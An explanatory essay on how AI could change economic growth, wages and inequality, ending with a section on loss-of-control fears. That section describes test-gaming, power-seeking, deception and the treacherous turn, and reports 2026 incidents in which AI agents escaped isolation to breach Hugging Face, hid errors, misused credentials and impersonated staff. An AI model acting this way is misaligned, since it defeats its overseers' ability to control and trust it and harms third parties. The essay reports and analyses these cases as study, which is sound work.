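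When people do the research, *R* depends mainly on how many people there are. Suppose instead that machines do it, and that *R* grows in proportion to *A*, so machines that are twice as good do twice as much research. The growth rate is then proportional to *A* to the power *a* − *b*. As technology improves, growth speeds up if *a* is greater than *b*, meaning *r* is greater than 1, and slows down if *r* is less than 1.

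Suppose *a* is 1 and the first doubling of technology takes ten years. If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes about seven years, the one after that takes five, and an infinite number of doublings fit into about 34 years. Nothing physical can double infinitely often, so growth would accelerate until something outside the equation stopped it, such as a shortage of energy. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes ten years. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling takes 20 years and the one after that takes 40.

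Korinek and colleagues use an *r* of about 0.35 for the economy as a whole, drawing on a 2020 study of declining research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. A value this far below 1 would, on its own, make the loop fade quickly. But better technology can also make the economy richer, so that it can pay for more research. If each doubling of technology led to three doublings of research input, the loop would accelerate even with an *r* of 0.35, because 3 × 0.35 is slightly more than 1.

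The value may also be different for AI research, where a better algorithm immediately lets the same chips do more work. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) modelled an explosive acceleration driven by automated research. The model behind the three scenarios cannot produce that result, because its new ideas never improve AI. It takes AI's capability in each year as an input, which has to include any progress AI makes by improving itself. The paper presenting the scenarios therefore describes its small research effect as a likely lower bound. Anton Korinek worked on both papers, so the difference comes more from what the models include than from a disagreement between rival schools.

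### Why growth has stayed at 2 percent

Anyone who expects growth to explode has to explain why it has not done so already. US income per person has grown along a steady trend of 2 percent a year since 1870, even though many inventions over that period also sped up research, such as the computers that replaced sums done by hand.

Jones offers a pessimistic reading in which growth would have slowed without the great inventions of the past. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI might be only the latest such invention needed to keep growth at 2 percent for a while longer.

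Computers are a particularly awkward case for optimists. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity has grown far less. As Jones points out, a computer can invert a matrix (a routine operation on a table of numbers) very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Computers have also become so cheap that they still account for only a few percent of the value the US economy produces, even though almost every firm uses them.

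Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, where they argued that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Economists describe these weak links with a production function, an equation that gives total output from the output of each task. With two equally important tasks, *X*₁ and *X*₂, a standard version is

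*Y* = [½*X*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*X*₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, the tasks are like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless. At 0.5, the formula simplifies to

*Y* = 1 ÷ (½/*X*₁ + ½/*X*₂).

Suppose a hospital needs diagnosis and nursing in equal measure, and each starts at 100, so that total output is also 100. If AI makes diagnosis ten times as productive, output rises to 182. If it makes diagnosis a hundred times as productive, output rises to 198. Even unlimited diagnosis would raise output only to 200, because patients would still need nursing.

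Jones and Tonetti use the same reasoning to calculate what would happen if AI made some part of the economy free and unlimited. If that part accounts for a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

They apply this to software, which is about 2 percent of GDP, and to all cognitive labour, which they take to be about a third.

| Elasticity σ | Gain from free software | Gain from free cognitive labour |
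|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

The claim that free software would make the country only 2 percent richer is thus based on an elasticity of 0.5. The better-known result for cognitive labour, a gain of 18 percent, is based on 0.3. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, while Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Economists have estimated the elasticity from changes in wages, prices and employment at a time when no technology could do most cognitive work, so they cannot be sure it will hold for AI.

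The formula also assumes that the people AI replaces add nothing to the work done in other jobs. In Jones and Tonetti's example, cognitive work earns half of all wages. If everyone who did it moved into the remaining human jobs and earned as much there, those jobs would have twice as much labour. With an elasticity of 0.3, the total gain would then be almost 50 percent instead of 18. The larger gain would take years to reach, because a lawyer, for example, would need time to become a good electrician.

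### Past automation and future growth

Jones and Tonetti also measured how much weak links have mattered in the past. They divided productivity growth in US private business into the parts that came from better machines, better workers, and moving tasks from workers to machines. They calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

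Automating a task brings almost no gain at first, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost about the same. The gain comes later, because machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the tasks people still did then would have increasingly held back growth, however good machines became at the rest.

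No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades, a step they call "heroic". By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In slides on the same work, they estimate that machines take over about 2 percent of the tasks people still do each year.

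The 87 percent depends heavily on those estimates. It falls to 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and rises to 134 percent with 0.5, which means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the calculation no longer gives a usable answer. Growth probably did come largely from moving work to machines, since a country with perfect looms and hand-dug fields would still be poor, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

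Jones and Tonetti then built a model of the future with both the research loop and weak links, in which automation produces more ideas and those ideas make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. They ran it with two sets of numbers. In one, the pattern of US private business since 1950 continues. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap between machines and people has grown by 9.5 points a year.

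| | As in private business | As in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the loop, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Eventual result | very slow rise towards 19% a year | explosion by about 2060 |

Φ (phi) extends *r* to cover the whole loop from research to ideas to output and back to research. Growth can explode only if Φ is above 1. In both simulations, doubling research input yields only a third of a doubling of ideas. In the private-business case, each doubling of ideas leads to almost three doublings of output, and hence of the research budget. In the computer case, it leads to about six.

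With the private-business numbers, the economy stays close to the old trend for a long time. In 2060, people are only 13 percent richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti tried versions in which machines eventually do everything, in which people always keep 3 percent of the tasks, and in which the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth is indistinguishable across these versions for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything. If people keep some essential tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

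A Φ of 0.95 is so close to the threshold that small changes in the inputs would push it over. For example, it exceeds 1 if owners of capital eventually receive 40 percent of income instead of the 36 percent in the model. Yet crossing the threshold would make little practical difference at first. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the time until growth explodes:

years ≈ 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate).

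With capital's share at 40 percent, Φ is about 1.08, so if growth starts at 2 percent a year, the explosion is some 600 years away. With the computer-industry numbers, the formula gives 23 years. In the full simulation, the explosion comes after about 40 years because weak links delay it.

The computer-industry simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, which the American economy has not had, so the date of 2060 is not a literal forecast. The simulation implies that growth would explode about 40 years after the whole economy began to behave like the computer industry, and only if no essential task had to be done by people.

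The numbers are also still changing. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti projected that people would be 19 percent richer by 2060 than on the old trend, and in March they cut that to 13 percent. In May, Jones presented somewhat faster growth in both simulations. In the computer case, for example, growth rose from 9.6 percent a year in the March version to 13 percent. In every version, growth starts slowly and then accelerates.

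### Would the last tasks take so long?

Many people who expect faster growth accept that weak links exist but doubt they will last for decades. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognized its parts ten years earlier. Coey was writing about the January version, but the objections also apply to the later simulations.

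One objection is that the model doesn't let inventors aim research at bottlenecks. New ideas raise productivity across all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In a real economy, an invention would earn the most in the tasks that hold up everything else. If diagnosis were free and nursing were scarce, hospitals would pay a great deal for a machine that could nurse. The last tasks should therefore be automated sooner than the model predicts, if money and effort can overcome the difficulty.

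Coey also objects that the model treats all ideas alike, so better AI cannot speed up AI research in particular. It also leaves out digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment and can do the same tasks as people. The model's figures for how research works come from decades when people did the research. If AI helps scientists search and combine earlier findings, ideas might not get harder to find as quickly as they did then.

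The historical pace of automation may also be a poor guide because engineers designed most past machines for one job or a few. A telephone switch, for example, could not learn to pick fruit. Each remaining task needed its own invention, which helps explain why machines took over only about 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year. A general-purpose AI that could learn new jobs might take over many at once, especially if it had a capable robot body. The tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for at least several decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Most of their examples require a body or a personal relationship, so a large part of the dispute is about robots.

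These objections are serious, but they do not show how fast growth would be. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. *GATE* (2025), a model associated with Epoch AI, includes some of the extensions Coey suggests. It separates computing hardware from other capital, links spending on AI research to the automation of tasks, and lets users change how strongly human work limits output. It also makes rapid expansion of computing and other capital costly, since only so many chip factories can be built in a year. Its results depend on the values users choose, so it cannot settle the argument by itself.

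Even if people were no longer the bottleneck, factories would still need energy, land and materials, experiments would still take time, and institutions might be slow to adopt what AI made possible. For this reason, Erdil and Besiroglu treated physical limits and regulation as open questions. Growth could therefore be much faster than in Jones and Tonetti's simulations but still well below 30 percent a year.

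GDP figures won't settle the dispute soon, since the private-business simulation looks almost the same for decades whatever happens to the last tasks. The pace of automation should be more informative. At Jones and Tonetti's starting rates, machines take on 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year in the private-business case and 4 percent in the computer case. If robots and AI agents took on 10 percent a year, including physical work that nobody had specifically designed them for, neither simulation would be a good guide.

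As another test, Shenk suggests watching whether scientific output begins to rise with computing power instead of the number of researchers. The evidence would have to be a rise in useful discoveries per dollar, such as drugs succeeding in trials more often, and not just more AI-written papers. If those gains made the next round of research faster, they would support the case for explosive growth. If each new advance needed ever more computing power, the feedback loop would be weakening.

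The weak links could also be visible in pay. If AI makes cognitive work cheap while human care, repairs and teaching stay scarce, pay in those scarce jobs should rise relative to office workers' pay. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, wages outside cognitive occupations are 34 percent higher in 2030 than they would be without AI, while wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower. If robots then began to do the scarce work too, that advantage would shrink.

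Which of the scenarios for 2030 is right should become clear much sooner. In the substantial scenario, the US economy grows by 5.4 percent in the year to 2030, faster than the 4.7 percent it reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. If growth is still close to 2 percent by then, AI's effect will have been closer to Acemoglu's estimate, at least in its first few years.

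## What happens to wages and inequality if machines can do all work?

If machines could do every kind of work, people could probably still find jobs, but employers would pay them little more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Most income would go to the owners of the machines. Several economists have reached this result by taking the task-based models that explain earlier automation and removing the tasks that only people can do.

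New tasks helped workers in the past because people could do them better or more cheaply than machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, explain why that might stop. They break jobs down into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and noticing from students' faces that they are confused. A new job mostly recombines small tasks that people already did in other jobs. The new occupation of prompt engineering, or writing good instructions for AI, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it. A machine that could do all the small tasks could therefore do a new job as soon as someone invented it, and the reinstatement effect would end.

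Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes machines taking over all work as the end of an era that began with the Industrial Revolution. Before then, land was scarce and labour was cheap, because the population grew until the land could support no more people. Once technology began to improve quickly and factories multiplied, labour became the scarce ingredient, and living standards in advanced economies rose about twentyfold. If firms could produce labour as they now produce machines, it would stop being scarce. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Korinek's prediction that labour could become "optional for the economy".

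Other economists doubt that this world is coming, or think it is the wrong thing to worry about. David Autor, who traced new kinds of work through census job titles, said on a Wall Street Journal panel in June 2026 that he did not expect a world in which judgement, empathy and know-how "have no economic value", according to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he was less worried about a shortage of jobs than about jobs that need no expertise, with everyone carrying boxes from the delivery truck to the front door. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* quotes the economist Martha Gimbel, who thinks the pressing question is how painful the transition will be. All of them could be right, since Korinek describes what happens if machines can do everything and Gimbel is asking about the years before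 that.

### Are workers like horses?

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that workers might lose their jobs to machines, as farm horses had lost their work to tractors. Earlier machines had not replaced horses, and railways even made more work for them, since something had to haul goods to and from the station. Then engines took over the hauling too. A horse's work was soon worth less than its feed, so farmers stopped breeding horses, though they might still have found a use for one that cost nothing to keep.

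Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them. Someone whose wage fell to almost nothing could still live well on dividends if they owned enough shares. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel report that 42 percent of Americans own no stock and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. These people are closer to the position of horses because they have little or no income from capital to replace lost wages.

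A majority without capital could also vote to tax the minority who had it. The state would first need a new source of revenue to replace taxes on labour. In an interview excerpted on Conversable Economist, Korinek estimates that labour earns about two-thirds of all income and that taxes on it probably bring in more than two-thirds of revenue. Voters might also lose influence once nobody needed their work.

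Firms need customers with money, but those customers don't have to be workers. The owners of machines would have plenty of money, and could spend it on yachts, rockets or more data centres, all made by machines. This weakens a third common answer, that firms need well-paid workers as customers. Spending supports wages only if some buyers want things made by people.

### A machine that costs a dollar an hour

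Suppose firms can rent as many machine-hours as they want at $1 each, and the machine matches a worker at every task. No firm would pay a person $20 an hour. A person who asked for 95 cents would find plenty of work, because each hour would save the firm 5 cents. So people can still have jobs, but the wage cannot stay much above $1. Some employers might pay slightly more because they like having people around.

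The principle of comparative advantage is usually meant for a harder case, in which the machine is better at everything. If a machine can write 20 reports or cook 4 meals in an hour, and a person can write 5 reports or cook 2 meals, the person is a quarter as fast at writing but half as fast at cooking. At $1 per machine-hour, a report costs 5 cents and a meal costs 25 cents. The person can earn 25 cents an hour by writing or 50 cents by cooking, so they cook. Comparative advantage correctly predicts that the person will have work and what kind of work it will be, but the price of the machine determines the pay.

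But if nobody could build more machines, and the existing ones were so busy with valuable work that they rented for $100 an hour, the same cook could earn up to $50. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this idea in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* by asking whether people would trade with ants. Trading with a much less capable partner can be worthwhile when one's own time has better uses. The argument works as long as the AI's time stays expensive.

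Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works this out for a whole economy. In this model AI can do any job if it gets enough computing power, or "compute", and the supply of compute keeps growing. Take the task at which a person is hardest to replace, and let *C* be the compute it would take to replace an hour of that work. If a unit of compute adds *A* to output, then in the long run

hourly wage ≤ *A* × *C*.

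For the cook, *C* is half a machine-hour. The wage equals *A* × *C* if AI and people both do the work. It is lower if only people do it, since firms leave a job to people only when automating it would cost more than their wages. Restrepo's examples of work that people might keep include crafts and hospitality. Such work could last indefinitely, but its pay could not keep rising.

Restrepo also explains why machines would eventually do some of every kind of essential work. If only people did one part, their output would stay roughly fixed while the machines' output grew, and that part would increasingly limit total output. At some point it would be worth using machines there too. Similarly, when a small country trades one good for another with a very large country, the large country may keep making both, and its costs then determine the prices at which they trade.

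Labour's share of income falls towards zero in this economy even though nobody's wage does. Wages stop growing, while output grows as fast as compute. If *H* is the compute it would take to replace everyone and *Q* is all the compute in existence, labour's share is at most

*H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*).

When there is 99 times as much compute as it would take to replace everyone, workers receive at most 1 percent of income.

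### How wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh model how wages change as the economy moves toward full automation. Machines take over the simplest tasks first, then harder ones. This automation raises wages through the productivity effect and lowers them through the displacement effect. Firms also build more machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. The path of wages depends on whether automation or the building of machines goes faster.

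A small version of their model shows how much this matters. Suppose all tasks are equally important, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and a machine and a worker are equally good at any task that both can do. With *L* workers, *K* machines and a share *m* of tasks that machines can do,

output = 1 ÷ (*m*²/*K* + (1 − *m*)²/*L*)

for as long as labour is scarce, which means that *m* is below *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*). Beyond that point there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need. Some of them do the same work as machines, for the same pay, and output is simply *K* + *L*. With one worker, the results are as follows, where a wage of 1 is what the worker could produce with no machines at all.

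| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 80% | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 20 | 13.9 | 7.7 | 56% |
| 95% | 20 | 21 | 1.1 | 5% |
| 95% | 100 | 86.8 | 18.8 | 22% |
| 100% | 100 | 101 | 1 | 1% |

When 80 percent of work is automated, wages collapse if there are only 4 machines but recover strongly once there are 20. At 95 percent, a worker with 100 machines earns more than ever, because the remaining 5 percent of the work is essential and only the worker can do it. Once machines can do that work too, the wage drops from 18.8 to 1, and adding more machines does not raise it. A long rise in wages is therefore poor evidence that they will keep rising.

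Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In "business as usual", some tasks are always too hard for machines, and output and wages rise at about the pace of the past century. In two others, machines can do every task after 20 years in one and after 5 years in the other, the range the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. Growth in these two is about ten times faster than in business as usual, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth, AI quickly takes over a large block of work, such as office jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse early and recover after enough investment.

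These results all depend on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. Korinek and Suh argue that they do, because the brain can perform only so much computation. That is a good reason to think machines could eventually match people, but we can't infer from it when they would. In the simulations, automation also advances on a fixed schedule regardless of wages. In reality, firms would have less reason to automate a job whose wage had just collapsed, so automating the last tasks could take longer.

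Restrepo is more optimistic, concluding that AGI cannot make workers as a group poorer than they were before it. If it did, some of them could move to a zone without AGI and produce as before. This is correct in the model, where the economy before AGI has no compute and workers need no other inputs. Likewise, the final wage of 1 in the table is no lower than what a worker could produce alone. But workers today use power stations, trucks and computers, and earn far more than they could alone. A zone without AGI would have to bid against the AGI economy for those things. Workers could therefore end up better off than people without machines but much worse off than they are now.

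### What might keep wages up?

Limited computing power could protect wages for quite a while. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers could together perform about 10²¹, a figure from 2023. By these numbers, computing power would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match 8 billion brains. If it doubled every year, that would take 16 to 23 years. However, the brain's capacity is only a rough guide to how much computing power a task needs. Korinek and Suh point out that an addition takes a computer one operation but may occupy a part of the brain capable of billions. If most paid work is more like addition than like walking over rough ground, wages would lose this protection much sooner.

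A shortage of compute would also make the change gentler. In Restrepo's model, if AI can do a job but compute is scarce, firms automate only once it is worth the cost. Total wages rise throughout, though pay in a given occupation may fall for a time. If compute is plentiful but AI can't yet do the work, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some group's pay. Pay in an occupation may rise or fall as AI learns to do its earlier tasks, but it always falls when AI learns to do the last one.

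Customers may also insist on having people do some jobs. Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic" for jobs that society reserves for humans, such as priest and judge, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo is more sceptical. An AI therapist might know a patient perfectly, never tire and be available at any hour, and few parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it came from a machine.

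That is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well. It is less persuasive for a wedding singer or a football match, where the person is part of what the customer pays for. No amount of compute would replace such work, so Restrepo's ceiling on wages would not apply. If people always spent a tenth of their income on it, labour would keep a tenth of all income, and in an economy twenty times as large, total wages would be higher than they are today. Those wages could be very unequal, though, because audiences favour a few stars, and a billion people cannot all earn a living as singers. Trammell and Patel add that full automation requires only a machine-made alternative close enough to stop customers from spending a growing share of their money on human work. Nobody knows how many human services will have such an alternative, but customers' preference for people is probably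 the most important reason to expect decent wages.

Scarce land and materials would slow AI's effects on the economy, but they would make things worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource that nobody can produce more of, growth eventually stalls and wages collapse anyway. If a robot factory can earn more from a field than a family can by growing food there, the factory will outbid the family. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that wages and land rents combined would still rise, although a tenant would receive only the wages.

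Cheaper goods would help workers up to a point. If a machine matches a worker at everything, an hour's pay buys what a machine makes in an hour, whether that costs $1 or 10 cents. Lower prices therefore keep low-paid workers from starving, but don't give them a share of the growth that comes from having more machines. Korinek expects computers and robots to become cheaper relative to other things, while energy, food and housing may become more expensive. Poor households already spend much of their money on food and housing, so average prices could fall without helping them much.

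### Owners and everyone else

Automation has so far widened the gaps between workers with different skills, which a worker could hope to cross through education. It has also enriched owners of capital, and in *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) argue that studies which look only at wages miss this part of its effect on inequality. Under full automation, gains to owners of capital would make up nearly all of that effect. A surgeon and a porter would have more in common with each other than with someone who owned a data centre. Growiec and colleagues note that each person has only one brain but can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children.

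Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without end because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without more people to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. One review of 2,419 estimates found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that capital is a poor substitute for labour. But robots that work without people stay useful however many there are, so accumulating capital would no longer push its return down and wages up.

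Income inequality would depend on who owned what at the start. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.75 for American wealth and 0.42 for American incomes before taxes and benefits. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

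The mix is not the same, which makes matters worse. Public shares, which should gain from automation, belong mostly to the rich:

| American households by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock they own |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

The poorer half of the population holds about half of its wealth in property, usually people's own homes, and ordinary houses don't help make robots. Many of the fastest-growing firms don't sell shares to the public while they are small. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now.

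Small differences in saving and returns would then compound with nothing to correct them. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 8 percent a year and the other by 6, the first family is two and a half times as rich as the second after 50 years and more than six times as rich after a century. A family that spent its fortune could not earn it back by working. Poor countries would have a similar problem. They have been catching up by combining foreign machines with cheap labour, and cheap labour would no longer be an advantage.

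Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep worldwide tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that they jump from the idea that capital will replace labour more easily to an economy in which labour's share of income is zero. For capital to grow without limit, investors must always earn enough to make saving worthwhile and to replace what wears out or becomes obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, the return before depreciation has to stay above 33 percent forever. If it falls below that, capital stops growing, perhaps with 70 or 80 percent of income going to its owners. Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would discourage investment and so lower wages for as long as workers still mattered to production.

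Albrecht is right that zero is an extreme case, and the point about taxes is serious. But the obsolescence argument is less damaging than it looks, because hardware becomes obsolete when better hardware gets cheaper, and savers can then buy more with the same money. A labour share of 20 percent is not very reassuring either. The share is now about 60 percent, so the economy would have to triple just to keep total wages where they are. If shareholdings were distributed as in the table, half the population would receive almost none of the remaining 80 percent of income.

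Other critics think Trammell and Patel are too optimistic in assuming that today's owners will keep what they own. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports that the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to expect AI to do everything while property law stays as it is. A reader who commented on the essay expects AI systems to end up with the capital, since they would understand new kinds of assets better than any human investor. Shareholders also rely on courts and police to enforce their claims, and in a fully automated economy machines would do that work too.

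## Why do safety researchers fear losing control of AI, beyond losing jobs to it?

Economists who study full automation assume that somebody owns the machines and can tell them what to do. AI safety researchers doubt that the owners will have that control. They worry that companies will build AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and that people will then be unable to correct the systems or switch them off. Owners would lose as much as workers, and taxing capital or handing out shares would not help, since neither policy gives anyone control over a machine that has stopped following instructions.

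### A fear with its own history

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". Butler wrote that machines were developing much faster than animals had, and that more and more people spent their lives tending them. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, well looked after but no longer in charge. He proposed destroying every machine immediately. The letter is partly a joke, but it is about who will rule, with little about jobs or wages.

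In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, distinguished the fear of losing jobs to machines from the fear of losing control to them. He expected intellectuals to oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought the intellectuals were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. But he thought the machines would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He took this idea from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

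The American mathematician Norbert Wiener feared losing control of machines as well as losing jobs to them. In 1949 he wrote to the head of the car workers' union to warn of factories without workers. His 1960 article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" is about losing control. By then a draughts program had learned to beat the person who wrote it, so a machine could clearly do things its maker had not foreseen. If it also acted faster than people could follow, they might notice a mistake only after the damage was done. Wiener concluded that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into such a machine was the one they really wanted.

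I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, gave a reason why this might happen suddenly. He wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". It is the research feedback loop from the growth models, applied to AI itself. Good thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

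The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas together in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. In his best-known example, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclips and paperclip factories. It has no malice towards people, but its goal gives it no reason to spare them. More recent work on existential risk, such as Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), still starts from Good and Bostrom.

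### The argument, premise by premise

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into steps that people can dispute one at a time. The report is about AI systems that are better than the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to work out what they could gain from power over people. They need not be conscious, or better than people at everything.

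Carlsmith gave each premise a probability of coming true by 2070, assuming that the ones before it were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
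| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10 percent. Small disagreements about each premise can produce a large disagreement about the total. Someone who gave the first five premises 90 percent each would get 56 percent, while someone who halved Carlsmith's figures for the difficulty of building safe systems and for the permanent loss of power would get a little above 1 percent. Nobody measured these probabilities, and they are mainly useful for finding where two people disagree.

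The difficulty of building safe systems comes from the way developers make AI. They don't write a goal into the system. They give it a huge number of tasks, score what it does, and adjust its internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Suppose they train an agent to repair software, and it scores well whenever the software passes a set of tests. An agent that aimed at working software would do well in training, but so would an agent that aimed only at passing the tests. The developers might not learn which one they had until the agent came across a case where altering the tests was easier than repairing the software. (To have a goal, in this sense, is only to choose actions for their effect on some outcome. It doesn't require feelings.)

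Safety researchers argue that many different unintended goals would lead an AI to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with nearly any goal, and so does staying switched on. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. If each unintended goal led to a different kind of misbehaviour, the result would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. The convergence is much weaker for small goals, since an agent that has to book a flight by five o'clock gains nothing from taking over a data centre. But companies also want agents that can manage a long research project or run a business, and those agents would nearly always have a use for more resources.

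Competition makes it more likely that somebody will use an unsafe AI system despite the warning signs. A developer who suspects a problem can delay a release, but a rival may not, and an unsafe system that earns money is hard to tell from a safe one until something goes wrong.

The last part of the argument is whether people could recover. Companies usually make products safe by waiting for failures and fixing them. But a system that could plan would have a reason to hide its faults, because a correction would stop it from reaching its goal. Bostrom described an extreme case, the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak but no longer does so once nobody can stop it. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that people would prevent a permanent loss of power, even after a trillion dollars of damage. A disaster of that size would also give every government a reason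 to act.

Hardly any of this applies to a power loom or a robot arm. Either can kill its operator, but neither makes plans or has goals that gaining power would serve. Engineers inspecting a loom don't have to wonder whether it is working properly only because they are watching, and a broken loom stays where it is until somebody repairs it. The exception is competitive pressure, since mill owners who doubted the new machines had to buy them anyway or lose business to rivals who bought them. Ricardo saw the same pressure between countries.

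### What AI agents did in 2026

This argument rested on thought experiments for most of its history. Companies now use AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, and in 2026 several of these agents did things their developers had not wanted.

The most serious known loss-of-control incident became public in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of its agents gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the agents were looking for information about how the test would grade them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face,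 and they got past the controls meant to isolate them.

Other cases followed. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. The next month, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and set up a process for staff to report such problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). All involved unreleased models, which hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online, among other things, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October, agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed the research group's website and impersonated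 staff, but got no private data.

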